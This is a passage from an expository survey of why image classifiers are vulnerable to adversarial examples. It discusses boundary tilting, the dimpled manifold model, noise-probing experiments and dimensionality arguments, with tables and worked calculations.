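| Task | Regularisation | Deviation angle, as a share of a right angle | Distance from mean image to boundary, relative to nearest-centroid |
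|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white half, 5% noise | yes | 0.032 | 99.9% |
| Black or white half, 5% noise | none | 0.97 | 4.7% |
| MNIST, 3s against 7s | strongest | 0.048 | 99.7% |
| MNIST, 3s against 7s | weakest | 0.92 | 12.5% |

The last column is the cosine of the deviation angle, and assumes a boundary that passes through the midpoint between the means.

In the first task, the regularised machine had a training error of 2.2%, slightly below the 2.5% floor, so it had overfitted a little. The unregularised machine had no training errors, so it had fitted even the arbitrary labels of the noise pictures. It could do this with almost no effect on the scores of ordinary pictures. The right half of every ordinary picture is uniform, so a pattern of weights that sums to zero over that half adds nothing to the picture's score. There are 4,999 independent patterns of this kind and only about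 500 noise pictures to fit. The resulting boundary lies very close to the ordinary pictures, and an almost invisible, fine-grained perturbation moves them across it.

On MNIST, the deviation angle grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the cost parameter. Test error was lowest at the fourth of the seven regularisation levels. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. As regularisation weakened, the weight vector changed from a recognisable difference of two digits into something like static.

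Tanay and Griffin examined the weights with principal component analysis, which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along them. They divided the 783 directions perpendicular to the line joining the means into 27 groups of 29. The most accurate machine used each group roughly in proportion to the data's spread along it, while the overfitted ones relied increasingly on low-variance groups. No machine put any weight on the last five groups, because the digits do not vary along those directions and so using them cannot help to fit a stray training image.

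### How preprocessing defeats the remedy

Regularisation worked in these tests because it acted on weights attached directly to pixels. Tanay and Griffin repeated the MNIST task after two standard kinds of preprocessing: pixelwise normalisation, which rescales each pixel to the same variance, and PCA whitening, which does the same for each principal component. Each time, they chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy.

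Normalisation and whitening both gave slightly better accuracy, with test errors of 1.2% and 1.5%. But the deviation angle was 0.95 of a right angle after normalisation, larger than at any level of regularisation without preprocessing, and 1.00 after whitening. Rescaling a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 magnifies it a thousandfold, so a weight of 1 on the rescaled direction is equivalent to a weight of 1,000 on the original one. The penalty on large weights applies only to the rescaled weight.

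After whitening, a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter a digit's label. Rounding errors had given some directions a tiny variance where there should have been none, and whitening had amplified it until it dominated the weights. The classifier did very well on ordinary digits, but random noise would also fool it. Tanay and Griffin noted that setting a minimum variance for rescaling would avoid this extreme case. More generally, the later layers of a deep network all work on transformed inputs, so penalising their weights need not keep the boundary away from the images in pixel space.

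### Does overfitting explain deep networks?

The type 2 perturbations of linear classifiers are faint, fine-grained and meaningless to a person, and so are the perturbations that fool GoogLeNet. Because of this resemblance, Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of boundary tilting, caused by overfitting. They added that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible, since these networks usually have more weights than training images.

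If the hypothesis is right, robustness should not reduce accuracy, because for any type 2 classifier there is always an equally accurate and less vulnerable one. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images. This resembles the type 1 trade-off, although it may only mean that adversarial training fails to find the best available network.

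A classifier can become more vulnerable to attack without getting worse on new data, as it would if it were overfitting in the usual sense. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) includes an experiment on artificial data with a two-layer ReLU network of 256 hidden units. As the number of features per training example grew, the network did better on unaltered inputs, but its error under attack rose on the standard measure. On a stricter measure, total error under attack fell because clean accuracy improved, but the part due to attacks near the boundary still grew.

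Another awkward result comes from a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They made adversarial examples against one network, labelled each with the wrong class the network had assigned, and trained a second network on only these images. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the second network classified ordinary test images well. If the perturbations were only a product of overfitting, the second network should have learned nothing useful from them. The team proposed instead that images contain "non-robust features", faint patterns that do predict the class.

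The result does not rule out other causes, however. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that arise from flaws in the classifier rather than properties of the data. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that vulnerability can also arise from "bugs" such as overfitting to a finite sample. Overfitting can therefore tilt a boundary, but there is little evidence that it explains the tilt in large image classifiers.

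### A boundary that clings to the images

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) also explains adversarial examples by a tilted boundary, but without overfitting. In the first phase of training, which lasts a few passes through the data, the boundary moves very close to the whole data submanifold. In the second, it slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

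Shamir and colleagues illustrated this with points on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, coloured red and blue like the squares of a chessboard. After training, the boundary was a nearly horizontal surface that stayed close to the sheet, passing just below the red squares and just above the blue ones, rather than a set of vertical walls between the squares. The network had used the third dimension, in which the data did not vary, because a gently rippling surface is easier to learn than a set of walls. An attacker therefore only has to move a point slightly up or down to change how the network classifies it. They noted that a close-up of the boundary between two neighbouring points shows the tilting that Tanay and Griffin described.

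High-dimensional boundaries are impossible to draw, so they tested the model by measuring distances. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly during the first few training passes and then fluctuated, as expected from the two phases. They also approximated the data submanifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then reconstructs it. This let them split an adversarial perturbation into parts along and perpendicular to the submanifold.

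| Dataset | Perturbation length ÷ length of its part along the submanifold | Same ratio for a random vector | Share of the change in scores due to the part along the submanifold | Length of an attack confined to the submanifold, against an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 2% | 5.7 times |

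Shamir and colleagues argued that these figures supported their claim that networks develop large gradients perpendicular to the submanifold. But any random vector is nearly perpendicular to a thin submanifold, since most directions lead off it. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations were less perpendicular than random vectors.

The last two columns add little to the first. If a network is roughly linear near an image and the attack follows its gradient, the part of the attack along the submanifold should produce a share of the effect equal to 1 divided by the square of the ratio, which gives 7%, 3% and 3%. The attack confined to the submanifold should be longer by a factor of about the ratio, and it was. So the measurements show gradients that are about as perpendicular to the submanifold as a random direction would be.

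Boundary tilting requires only that the tilt have little effect on how real images are classified. The ratios imply that the perturbations lie at 74° to 80° from the submanifold, so most of the network's sensitivity is in directions that carry little information about real images. Attacks confined to those directions were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones.

The autoencoder is a weak point in the method. On average, its reconstructions were 2.1 away from the original MNIST digits and 7.9 away from the CIFAR-10 photographs, while the perturbations from ordinary attacks were only about 1.0 and 0.3 long. The approximate submanifold was therefore much further from the images than the length of the perturbations it was supposed to classify. Shamir and colleagues used only the submanifold's local orientation, which may be more accurate than its position, but they had no way to check this.

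### Weights that training never changes

A theorem about small networks shows how a network could become sensitive to directions in which the data do not vary, without any overfitting. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, assumed that all the data lie exactly on a linear subspace of the input space. Training starts from random weights, and each step of gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weights by a linear combination of training images, which also lies in the subspace. The part of each weight vector perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training.

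That leftover part has no effect on any real image, but it gives the network a slope in directions that the data never use. If the input has *d* dimensions, *ℓ* of them off the subspace, and *k* of the *m* hidden units are active for an image, the slope perpendicular to the subspace is, with high probability, at least

√( *kℓ* / (2*md*) )

When half the units are active and nine tenths of the dimensions lie off the subspace, the slope is at least 0.47. If the slope held steady, a step of at most about 6 would reduce a score of 3 to zero. A typical 784-dimensional input in this setting has a length of around 28.

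A steep slope at one point does not guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed one by adding up the leftover parts of the hidden units with suitable signs. The resulting direction works for every image on the subspace, and only the length of the step varies. The proof requires at least 32(*m* − 1) log(*m*²*d*) dimensions off the subspace, which for *d* = 784 inputs allows at most *m* = 3 hidden units. They called this condition a limitation of their technique, and the result about the slope does not need it.

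The support vector machines of 2016 had no weight in directions without variance because their weight vectors are combinations of training images, with no random initialization. A network's boundary is already tilted when gradient descent begins, and nothing in training pushes it to straighten. This fits the gradients that Shamir and colleagues measured, which were oriented almost randomly relative to the submanifold.

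The theory also suggests two remedies. The first is to start with smaller random weights. If their variance is 1/*d*² instead of the usual 1/*d*, the slope off the subspace is so small that an attack would have to be about as long as the image. The second is an L2 penalty, which shrinks the leftover weights by a constant factor at every training step. Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights increased the distance to the boundary for ordinary attacks and for attacks off the subspace, but barely changed it for attacks within the subspace.

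Real images lie only approximately on a flat subspace. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 principal components account for 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 do. The remaining directions have a little variance, so training adjusts the weights there slightly. Both mechanisms could then operate at once, with the weights keeping some of their random initial values and also overfitting to the small differences along these directions.

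Neither account easily explains why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks start from different random weights, so their leftover directions should differ, and a perturbation built from one network's directions should not fool the other. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) likewise assumes that the off-submanifold part of a perturbation is specific to one network, though it does not measure that part separately. It suppresses this part, for instance by resizing the image, to make attacks transfer better. Shamir and colleagues named transfer as the main open problem for their model.

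### Do adversarial examples leave the submanifold?

Boundary tilting predicts that the nearest adversarial examples lie off the data submanifold. This is hard to check on photographs because nobody knows exactly where the submanifold is. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes how David Stutz and colleagues avoided the problem in 2019 by generating images from a known process. Most adversarial examples for those images left the submanifold.

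They also found adversarial examples on the submanifold. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that Stutz and colleagues identified such examples as the classifier's ordinary generalisation errors. Salvatore and colleagues conclude from their existence that leaving the submanifold cannot be the full explanation. A supporter of boundary tilting can accept both statements, because the theory concerns errors that lie unusually close to an image, and attacks confined to the submanifold in the 2021 experiments had to go four to six times as far as unconfined ones.

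*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) disputes this view more directly. It approximated on-submanifold attacks with a generative model and, separately, with the main directions of variation in the data. Both kinds of attack succeeded more often than off-submanifold attacks. The conflict with the 2021 results may come from the approximations. An attack that moves through the images a generative model can produce can change an image far more than faint changes to a few pixels would, so its success rate is hard to compare with a shortest distance.

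Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, used a generative model to project adversarial examples onto an approximate submanifold, for networks trained on MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples made against adversarially trained networks were closer to the submanifold than those made against ordinary networks, and training with stronger attacks brought them closer still. They conjectured that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions, so that the shortest path across the boundary leads toward the other class and makes the image look more like that class.

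They tested the conjecture only on points from two bell-shaped clouds in two dimensions, where the ordinary network had a tilted boundary and adversarial training straightened it. Shamir and colleagues explained the same observation without any straightening. In their model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, which increases the distance to the boundary off the submanifold but leaves the distance along it about the same, so the attack shifts towards the submanifold. The distances measured on real images fit both explanations.

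Newer work studies larger models and the features inside them. *GeoDetect* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs for ImageNet. The features of attacked images had more of their length in the directions where those of unaltered images have the least. Boundary tilting predicts this difference, but any attack that moves features without regard to where the data lie would also produce it. *GeoDetect* uses the difference to detect attacks and does not measure how close the boundary is to the images.

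*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) attributes vulnerability to classes that cannot be separated along the directions in which the data vary most. Like Tanay and Griffin, it treats these high-variance directions as on the submanifold and low-variance directions as off it. To classify every image correctly, a classifier must then use the low-variance directions, which tilts its boundary, as happened when the unregularised machine was trained on the noise pictures. If this is usual in photographs, some of the tilt is needed for accuracy and is type 1 rather than type 2.

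## Are adversarial examples isolated points or broad regions?

The early explanations differ on what surrounds an adversarial image. If errors occur in tiny pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues proposed, the image is surrounded by correctly classified ones, and almost any further change to its pixels should restore the right label. If the image has instead crossed a smooth boundary, as in both the linearity hypothesis and boundary tilting, it lies at the edge of a large misclassified region, and the wrong label should survive considerable further change.

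Researchers therefore began to perturb images that were already adversarial. Tabacof and Valle (2015) pointed out in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* that the results also matter in practice, because adversarial images that are isolated or confined to very thin pockets are much less worrying than ones from large, compact regions.

Random noise can fail to reveal that a region is thin in one direction. Noise of length *L* in *d* dimensions moves an image only about *L*/√*d* along any one direction, as in the dot-product argument. If the region is a small ball, noise longer than its radius nearly always carries the image out, but if it is a thin sheet, narrow in one direction and wide in all others, the image usually stays inside. For a colour picture with 146,523 values, a sheet one tenth as thick as the noise is long extends 19 standard deviations of the noise's movement across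 it on either side of an image at its centre. A wrong label that survives noise therefore shows that the region is wide in most directions. Testing whether it is also wide in the direction of the attack requires moving the image along that direction.

### Noise, blur and autoencoders

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, began by assuming that a network's "blind spots" were small and localised, and hoped that a little noise would move images out of them. They trained four networks on MNIST, with test errors from 0.9% to 2.0%, and attacked them with the 2013 search. To save computing time, they used one value of the constant *c* for each network instead of running a line search for every image, and chose it so that the attack succeeded on about 99% or more of the digits. A shared constant pushes the easier digits further past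 the boundary than necessary, which makes their wrong labels harder to change. The average distortion was between 0.084 and 0.098.

They then added Gaussian noise to the input and every hidden layer of a convolutional network, and averaged the predictions over 20 runs. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, about the size of the distortions. The procedure restored the correct label for only a little over 35% of the adversarial digits, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary ones.

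Blurring worked better. The table gives the error rates after a Gaussian blur over a window 5 or 11 pixels wide.

| Network | Ordinary digits, no blur | Ordinary, 5 | Ordinary, 11 | Adversarial digits, no blur | Adversarial, 5 | Adversarial, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 99.9% | 43.5% | 62.8% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.5% | 14.8% | 99.9% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
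| Autoencoder-based | 2.0% | 3.2% | 16.6% | 99.6% | 68.3% | 78.8% |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 100% | 53.8% | 43.8% |

Unlike a random disturbance, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels fine-grained patterns. Gu and Rigazio inferred that most of the adversarial perturbation is fine-grained, so blurring partly undoes the attack, and its success is better evidence about the perturbation than about the size of the region.

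The same is true of their autoencoders. One kind learned to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. With such an autoencoder in front of it, each network misread only 2.2% to 2.7% of the adversarial digits made against it, and at most 9.2% when the autoencoder had learned from attacks on a different network. A denoising autoencoder trained only to remove Gaussian noise still cut the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%. But an autoencoder and network combined had adversarial examples of their own, which needed only about half as much distortion as those for the network alone.

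Gu and Rigazio concluded from the noise results that the blind spots are relatively large in volume and locally continuous, contrary to their starting assumption. The evidence is suggestive, but noise restored the correct labels for a sizeable minority of the digits in the convolutional network, and the shared constant *c* favoured the wrong labels.

### Moving along the direction of the attack

In the same month, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reported a test of the fast gradient sign direction, along which noise hardly moves an image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved a picture of a 4 step by step along this direction, forwards and backwards, and recorded the logits for all ten digits from a maxout network trained in the ordinary way.

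As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy varied the perturbation size *ε* along one direction, the correct label held only for a short stretch around the original image, and beyond that the wrong labels were stable over wide ranges of *ε*. They concluded that the errors fill contiguous stretches of this line, "not in fine pockets", which should have made the predicted digit flicker between right and wrong. In their account, a perturbation only has to point roughly the same way as the gradient and be large enough, so adversarial examples occur in broad subspaces.

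This evidence comes from one picture, one network and one line, and a line can pass through a region that is very thin in other directions. In his October 2016 lecture, Goodfellow showed maps of two-dimensional cross-sections that he had made with David Warde-Farley and Nicolas Papernot. Some followed adversarial directions and others random ones, under the caption "Adversarial examples are not noise". Later work cites a chapter that Warde-Farley and Goodfellow published that year for the claim that adversarial regions are contiguous and at least two-dimensional.

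### Probing 375 adversarial images

Tabacof and Valle ran a much larger test with random noise. They used three classifiers:

- logistic regression on MNIST, a linear classifier with about 7.5% error
- a convolutional network on MNIST, with 0.8% error
- OverFeat, a deep network that came fourth in the 2013 ImageNet classification contest, with 14.2% top-five error

They made 125 adversarial images for each classifier. For MNIST, they drew 125 correctly classified digits at random and picked one wrong label for each. For ImageNet, they took five photographs from each of five classes (abaya, ambulance, banana, kit fox and volcano) and made one adversarial image from each photograph for each of five wrong labels (schooner, bolete, hook, lemur and safe). They used the 2013 search as the attack and found the constant *c* by bisection.

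To probe the space around an adversarial image, they computed the mean and variance of the pixel changes the attack had made. They then drew fresh Gaussian noise with the same mean and between 1/32 and 32 times the variance, added it to the adversarial image, clipped the pixels to the valid range, and recorded the new label. They did this 100 times at each noise level, so every point on their summary graphs represents 12,500 probes. They put each original image through the same procedure.

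Tabacof and Valle had to add noise considerably stronger than the adversarial distortion to move the adversarial images completely out of their wrong class, especially for OverFeat. The adversarial images therefore lie in regions rather than at isolated points, but they were less stable than the original images under the same noise. Tabacof and Valle still called these regions "pockets", though the word now meant something much larger than it had in 2013.

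Individual images varied a lot around the averages. Some of the 125 adversarial images for a given classifier kept their wrong label at almost every noise level, while others lost it at low noise levels. On MNIST, more adversarial images returned to the correct class under logistic regression than under the convolutional network when a little noise was added, but at high noise levels more stayed adversarial under logistic regression.

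In a second experiment, Tabacof and Valle tested whether the shape of the noise distribution matters. The attack's pixel changes are not Gaussian, because a few pixels change far more than the rest. The experiment therefore used noise drawn from the actual distribution of those changes, with its variance unchanged. On ImageNet, this heavier-tailed noise changed more labels than Gaussian noise did, but on MNIST the two had similar effects. Nearly every ImageNet image either kept its label in all 100 probes or lost it in all of them.

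Tabacof and Valle suggested that linearity may not be the whole explanation, since a linear classifier seemed no more susceptible than a deep network on the same digits. In their own measurements, however, the linear classifier was fooled by smaller distortions. On a scale of 0 to 255, the attack's pixel changes had an average standard deviation of 18.3 for logistic regression and 23.0 for the convolutional network. For OverFeat, the figure was only 1.9.

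### What a flat boundary would do

The following illustrative calculation, which is not from Tabacof and Valle, addresses how much of this needs a special explanation. Suppose the boundary is flat and the attack moves an image straight through it, ending past the boundary by a tenth of the distortion's length. Suppose we then add noise with the same total length as the distortion.

Along the one direction that leads back through the sheet, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√*d* times the noise's total length. To get back, the image has to move a tenth of that length, which is 0.1√*d* standard deviations. For an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels, this is 2.8 standard deviations, and the noise has about a 0.3% chance of moving the image back. For an OverFeat input, with 146,523 values, it is 38 standard deviations, so the noise will practically never move the image back.

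Noise with 32 times the variance is 5.7 times as long. If the boundary is flat, this noise has about a 31% chance of moving the adversarial digit back across it, but still less than a one in a hundred billion chance of doing so for the photograph. The original image is nine times as far from the boundary as the adversarial one, so even the strongest noise would move the original digit across only about four times in a million.

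So a single flat boundary, with no pockets, predicts the main findings. Adversarial images resist noise of the same length as the adversarial distortion, they resist it much better on ImageNet than on MNIST, and the original images are more stable than the adversarial images from either dataset. The result depends on how far the attack overshoots the boundary. With an overshoot of 1% instead of 10%, the probability that noise of this length returns the image to its original class rises to 39% for the digit and 0.006% for the photograph. This sensitivity may be one reason why individual images behaved so differently.

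However, a flat boundary cannot explain why some OverFeat images lost their wrong label in all 100 probes, at noise no stronger than the distortion. Noise is as likely to move an image away from a flat boundary as towards it, so no more than half of the probes should cross back, however strong the noise is. Logistic regression, whose boundaries are flat, kept the most adversarial images at high noise levels, as you'd expect.

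The boundary must curve around these images. Noise of length *L* moves an image almost entirely sideways. If the boundary is shaped like the inside of a dome with radius *R*, this brings the image about *L*²/(2*R*) closer to it, whatever the sideways direction. In high dimensions, noise samples of a given strength all have nearly the same length, so either nearly all of them cross the boundary or nearly none do. This would explain the all-or-nothing pattern.

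### Narrow tips on broad regions

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, found this curvature more directly. They moved from an adversarial image in a random direction until the label changed, then recorded the distance and the new label. They used 1,000 perpendicular directions on CIFAR-10 and 784 on MNIST, where they moved both forwards and backwards along each.

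For images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which stops as soon as the label changes, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the correct class. If the boundary were flat, exactly one of every two opposite steps would do so. Such an image sits in a narrow tip of the error region, with the correct class on almost all sides, which is close to what the pocket explanation predicts.

The results change when the attacker goes a little further. He et al. built an attack that has to fool the network at 20 points at once: the image itself and 19 copies shifted in different random directions. They then tested each kind of adversarial image with a majority vote, classifying 100 random points from a small box around the image and taking the most common label.

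| Attack | Average distortion, MNIST (pixels 0 to 1) | Correct after vote, MNIST | Average distortion, CIFAR-10 (pixels 0 to 255) | Correct after vote, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% | 0 | 93% |
| Smallest change that works | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| Must also fool shifted copies | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |

The vote corrected 95% of the minimal MNIST examples. If the boundary had been flat, slightly more than half of the random points around each of them would have kept the wrong label, and the vote would have corrected almost none. But with about twice the distortion on MNIST, and only 1.4 times on CIFAR-10, the attack reached places where random disturbance no longer helped. (Most of the 16% in the last row are images that the one-step attack had failed to fool in the first place.)

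This helps reconcile the earlier results. The error region narrows to a tip near an image, and noise easily undoes an adversarial example that lies in the tip. Farther from the image, the region is wide enough for adversarial examples to survive noise. The early attacks probably went well past the tip, since their cross-entropy penalty produced larger perturbations than necessary.

Warren He and colleagues also confirmed that these deeper places are less stable than the surroundings of an ordinary image. A second classifier distinguished the more robust adversarial images from unaltered ones with 90.4% accuracy, using the distances to the decision boundary and the classes beyond it. They cautioned that a more sophisticated attack might find adversarial images whose surroundings look more normal.

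### Counting the directions that work

Noise tests and slices show that the regions have some width. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to measure this width by counting how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a network on the same image.

The count rests on a short piece of geometry. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss, and suppose that a perturbation works if it picks up at least a share *α* of the gradient's length. The squares of the shares that *g* has along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. If *k* perpendicular directions each have a share of at least *α*, then *kα*² ≤ 1, so

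*k* ≤ 1/*α*²

and Tramèr and colleagues showed how to construct a set that reaches this limit, rounded down to a whole number and capped at the number of dimensions. If the shortest path to a flat boundary has length *D* and the attacker may use perturbations of length *ε*, then *α* is *D*/*ε* and the number of directions is about (*ε*/*D*)².

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" searched for mutually perpendicular perturbations that caused errors on MNIST, allowing each an L2 norm of 5. It found an average of 44.28 per digit image on a fully connected network, with more than 200 for the most vulnerable images, and 15.18 on a convolutional network. Random mixtures of these perturbations, scaled to the same length, caused errors 99% of the time on the first network and 80% on the second, so most of the region between the directions is also adversarial. If the decision boundary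 is flat, mixtures reliably cause errors only if their weights are positive, because reversing a direction leads away from the boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues describe the result as a contiguous space of many dimensions, but their count measures how many independent directions an attacker can use with a perturbation of a given length. It is not the dimension of the adversarial region, because by continuity any misclassified input that is not on a decision boundary is surrounded by a small ball of errors with all 784 dimensions. The count also depends strongly on the permitted length. By the formula for a flat boundary, halving the length from 5 to 2.5 would leave a quarter as many directions, or about 11 on the fully connected network. A length of 5 is generous, since it exceeds the distance of 2.83 that Goodfellow measured between the closest 4 and 9.

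In a different search, Tramèr and colleagues looked only inside the linear region around each image. They found adversarial examples for 93% of the test digits, with an average of 2.58 perpendicular ones per digit. These numbers are smaller than the earlier ones, but the result is easier to interpret because errors with the same label cannot form separate pockets inside a linear region, just as they cannot in a softmax classifier.

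*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a similar count on photographs for Inception v3, using 500 correctly classified images, perturbations limited in max norm, and a search that stopped at 100 directions. The search found more than 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the images. For a version of the network trained on adversarial examples, at the larger perturbation sizes, it found no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient for about 80% of the images but at least 90 for most of the others. The paper attributes the zeros to gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient a poor guide to nearby errors without removing the errors. A low count can therefore mean that the search tried the wrong directions.

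*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confined attacks to a subspace of the input space. For ImageNet photographs, the full space had 150,528 dimensions. When the subspace was small, adversarial examples were hard to find even with large perturbations. Success depended consistently on the size of the subspace relative to the full space, so you could estimate a model's vulnerability to a restricted attacker by testing it against an unrestricted one. This roughly agrees with the square-root rule that Fawzi and colleagues had proved for nearly flat boundaries, so the failures in small subspaces do not mean that the regions of errors are small.

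### Errors under noise and the nearest adversarial example

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a network's error rate under noise is closely linked to the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If adversarial examples lay in pockets unrelated to the network's other mistakes, the error rate would be a poor guide to that distance.

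For a flat boundary the link is exact, because noise with a standard deviation of *σ* per pixel has the same standard deviation along the direction to the boundary. If the noise causes errors with probability *μ*, then

distance to the boundary = −*σ* Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations. For an error rate of 1%, the distance is 2.33*σ*. With *σ* = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 away, so the adversarial example isn't especially close. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. An adversarial example can seem surprisingly close simply because noisy images are so far away.

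Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained with noise and one with adversarial training. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and searched for the nearest error with a many-step gradient attack. Most results were close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

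They also drew slices through three points: a test image, an error found with random noise, and an error found with an attack. In the two slices they highlighted, both errors lay in the same connected region, and the boundary looked like a straight line. Some of their other slices looked more complicated. For the panda photograph in the ImageNet slice, the model classified 0.1% of copies with noise of *σ* = 0.08 as miniature poodles. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label found an error at only 0.024.

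The distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error helps show whether errors lie in scattered pockets. If *μ* is again the probability that the noise causes an error, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance is at most −*σ* Φ⁻¹(*μ*), and a flat boundary reaches this limit. Spreading errors of the same total probability over many scattered pockets would put most noisy copies closer to an error. Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found distances close to the limit for all five networks they tested. The errors therefore seem to be arranged much more like a half-space than like scattered pockets.

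Gradient attacks find only errors that the gradient leads to, so they can miss small error regions elsewhere, and the distances they measure to the nearest error are upper bounds. The formula also fails for some networks. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially became more robust to small perturbations but not to noise, which Ford and colleagues attributed to its departure from linear behaviour.

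### Large regions, little volume

These tests contradict the 2013 analogy's picture of finely scattered adversarial examples. Wrong labels persist along unbroken lines, across many perpendicular directions and under strong noise, and in at least some slices the errors from noise and from attacks belong to the same region. The closest thing to a pocket is the tip of an error region where a minimal attack stops. Experiments cannot rule out tiny specks of error that neither noise nor gradients find, but such specks would not explain the adversarial examples already found.

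The 2013 paper was right, though, that random sampling almost never hits the errors close to an image. *When adversarial examples are excusable* illustrates this with an artificial visual task that had nearly unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors lay near the true border between the classes, where a person would also hesitate, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removed most of the adversarial errors, an effect similar to the 90% reduction from confining attacks to the data submanifold. Noise training could hardly have done this if the errors had been isolated points that noise never reaches. It helped far less on MNIST in 2014, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found that the fast gradient sign method succeeded almost as often after training on random noise as before.

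Goodfellow and his co-authors claimed that most of the input space consists of adversarial examples and rubbish inputs, with correct answers only in a thin layer around the data. This is compatible with the 2013 claim that adversarial examples have "extremely low probability", because the two claims refer to different distances from the data. Very far from the data, almost every point gets a meaningless label, while close to an image, errors can take up almost no volume even when their region extends without limit.

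Errors beyond a flat boundary can fill a tiny share of the space around an image. Suppose the boundary is a distance *D* from the image and every point beyond it is an error. If we draw a ball of radius 2*D* around the image, the part beyond the boundary fits inside a smaller ball with √3/2, or about 0.87, times the radius. In *d* dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the *d*-th power of its radius, so the errors fill at most 0.87 of the original ball in one dimension, 0.65 in three, and less than one part in 10⁴⁸ in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit.

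## Does high dimension by itself make a classifier vulnerable?

High dimension explains why random noise misses the errors near an image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also used it to explain why those errors are so near. They argued that small changes to each pixel add up in the dot product, so an attacker with more pixels can shift the score further without changing any single pixel more. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin objected that the score itself also grows with the number of pixels.

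### A larger shift against a larger score

If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, the score grows as fast as the attacker's shift, as it did with the pixel-sum classifier for the line pictures. If every weight is again 0.1 in size and the attacker changes every pixel by 0.1, the shift on a 784-pixel digit is 7.84, which is not enough to overcome a score of 15. On a 40,000-pixel version the shift is 400, but the score is about 765, so the attack removes 52% of the score in both cases.

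Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s. They trained one linear support vector machine on the usual 28 by 28 digits and another on the same digits enlarged by linear interpolation to 200 by 200, or 51 times as many pixels. They added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel in both sets to make the images more varied. Both machines misclassified 2.7% of the test digits. Fooling each machine on 99% of the digits needed an L2 perturbation of length 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these lengths by the image width gives a typical change per pixel of about 0.16 at both sizes, and the altered digits looked equally damaged.

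Tanay and Griffin concluded from the enlarged digits that resolution cannot explain why the panda's perturbation was invisible while those on the digits are visible, even though GoogLeNet, which classified the panda, takes about 190 times as many input values as an MNIST classifier.

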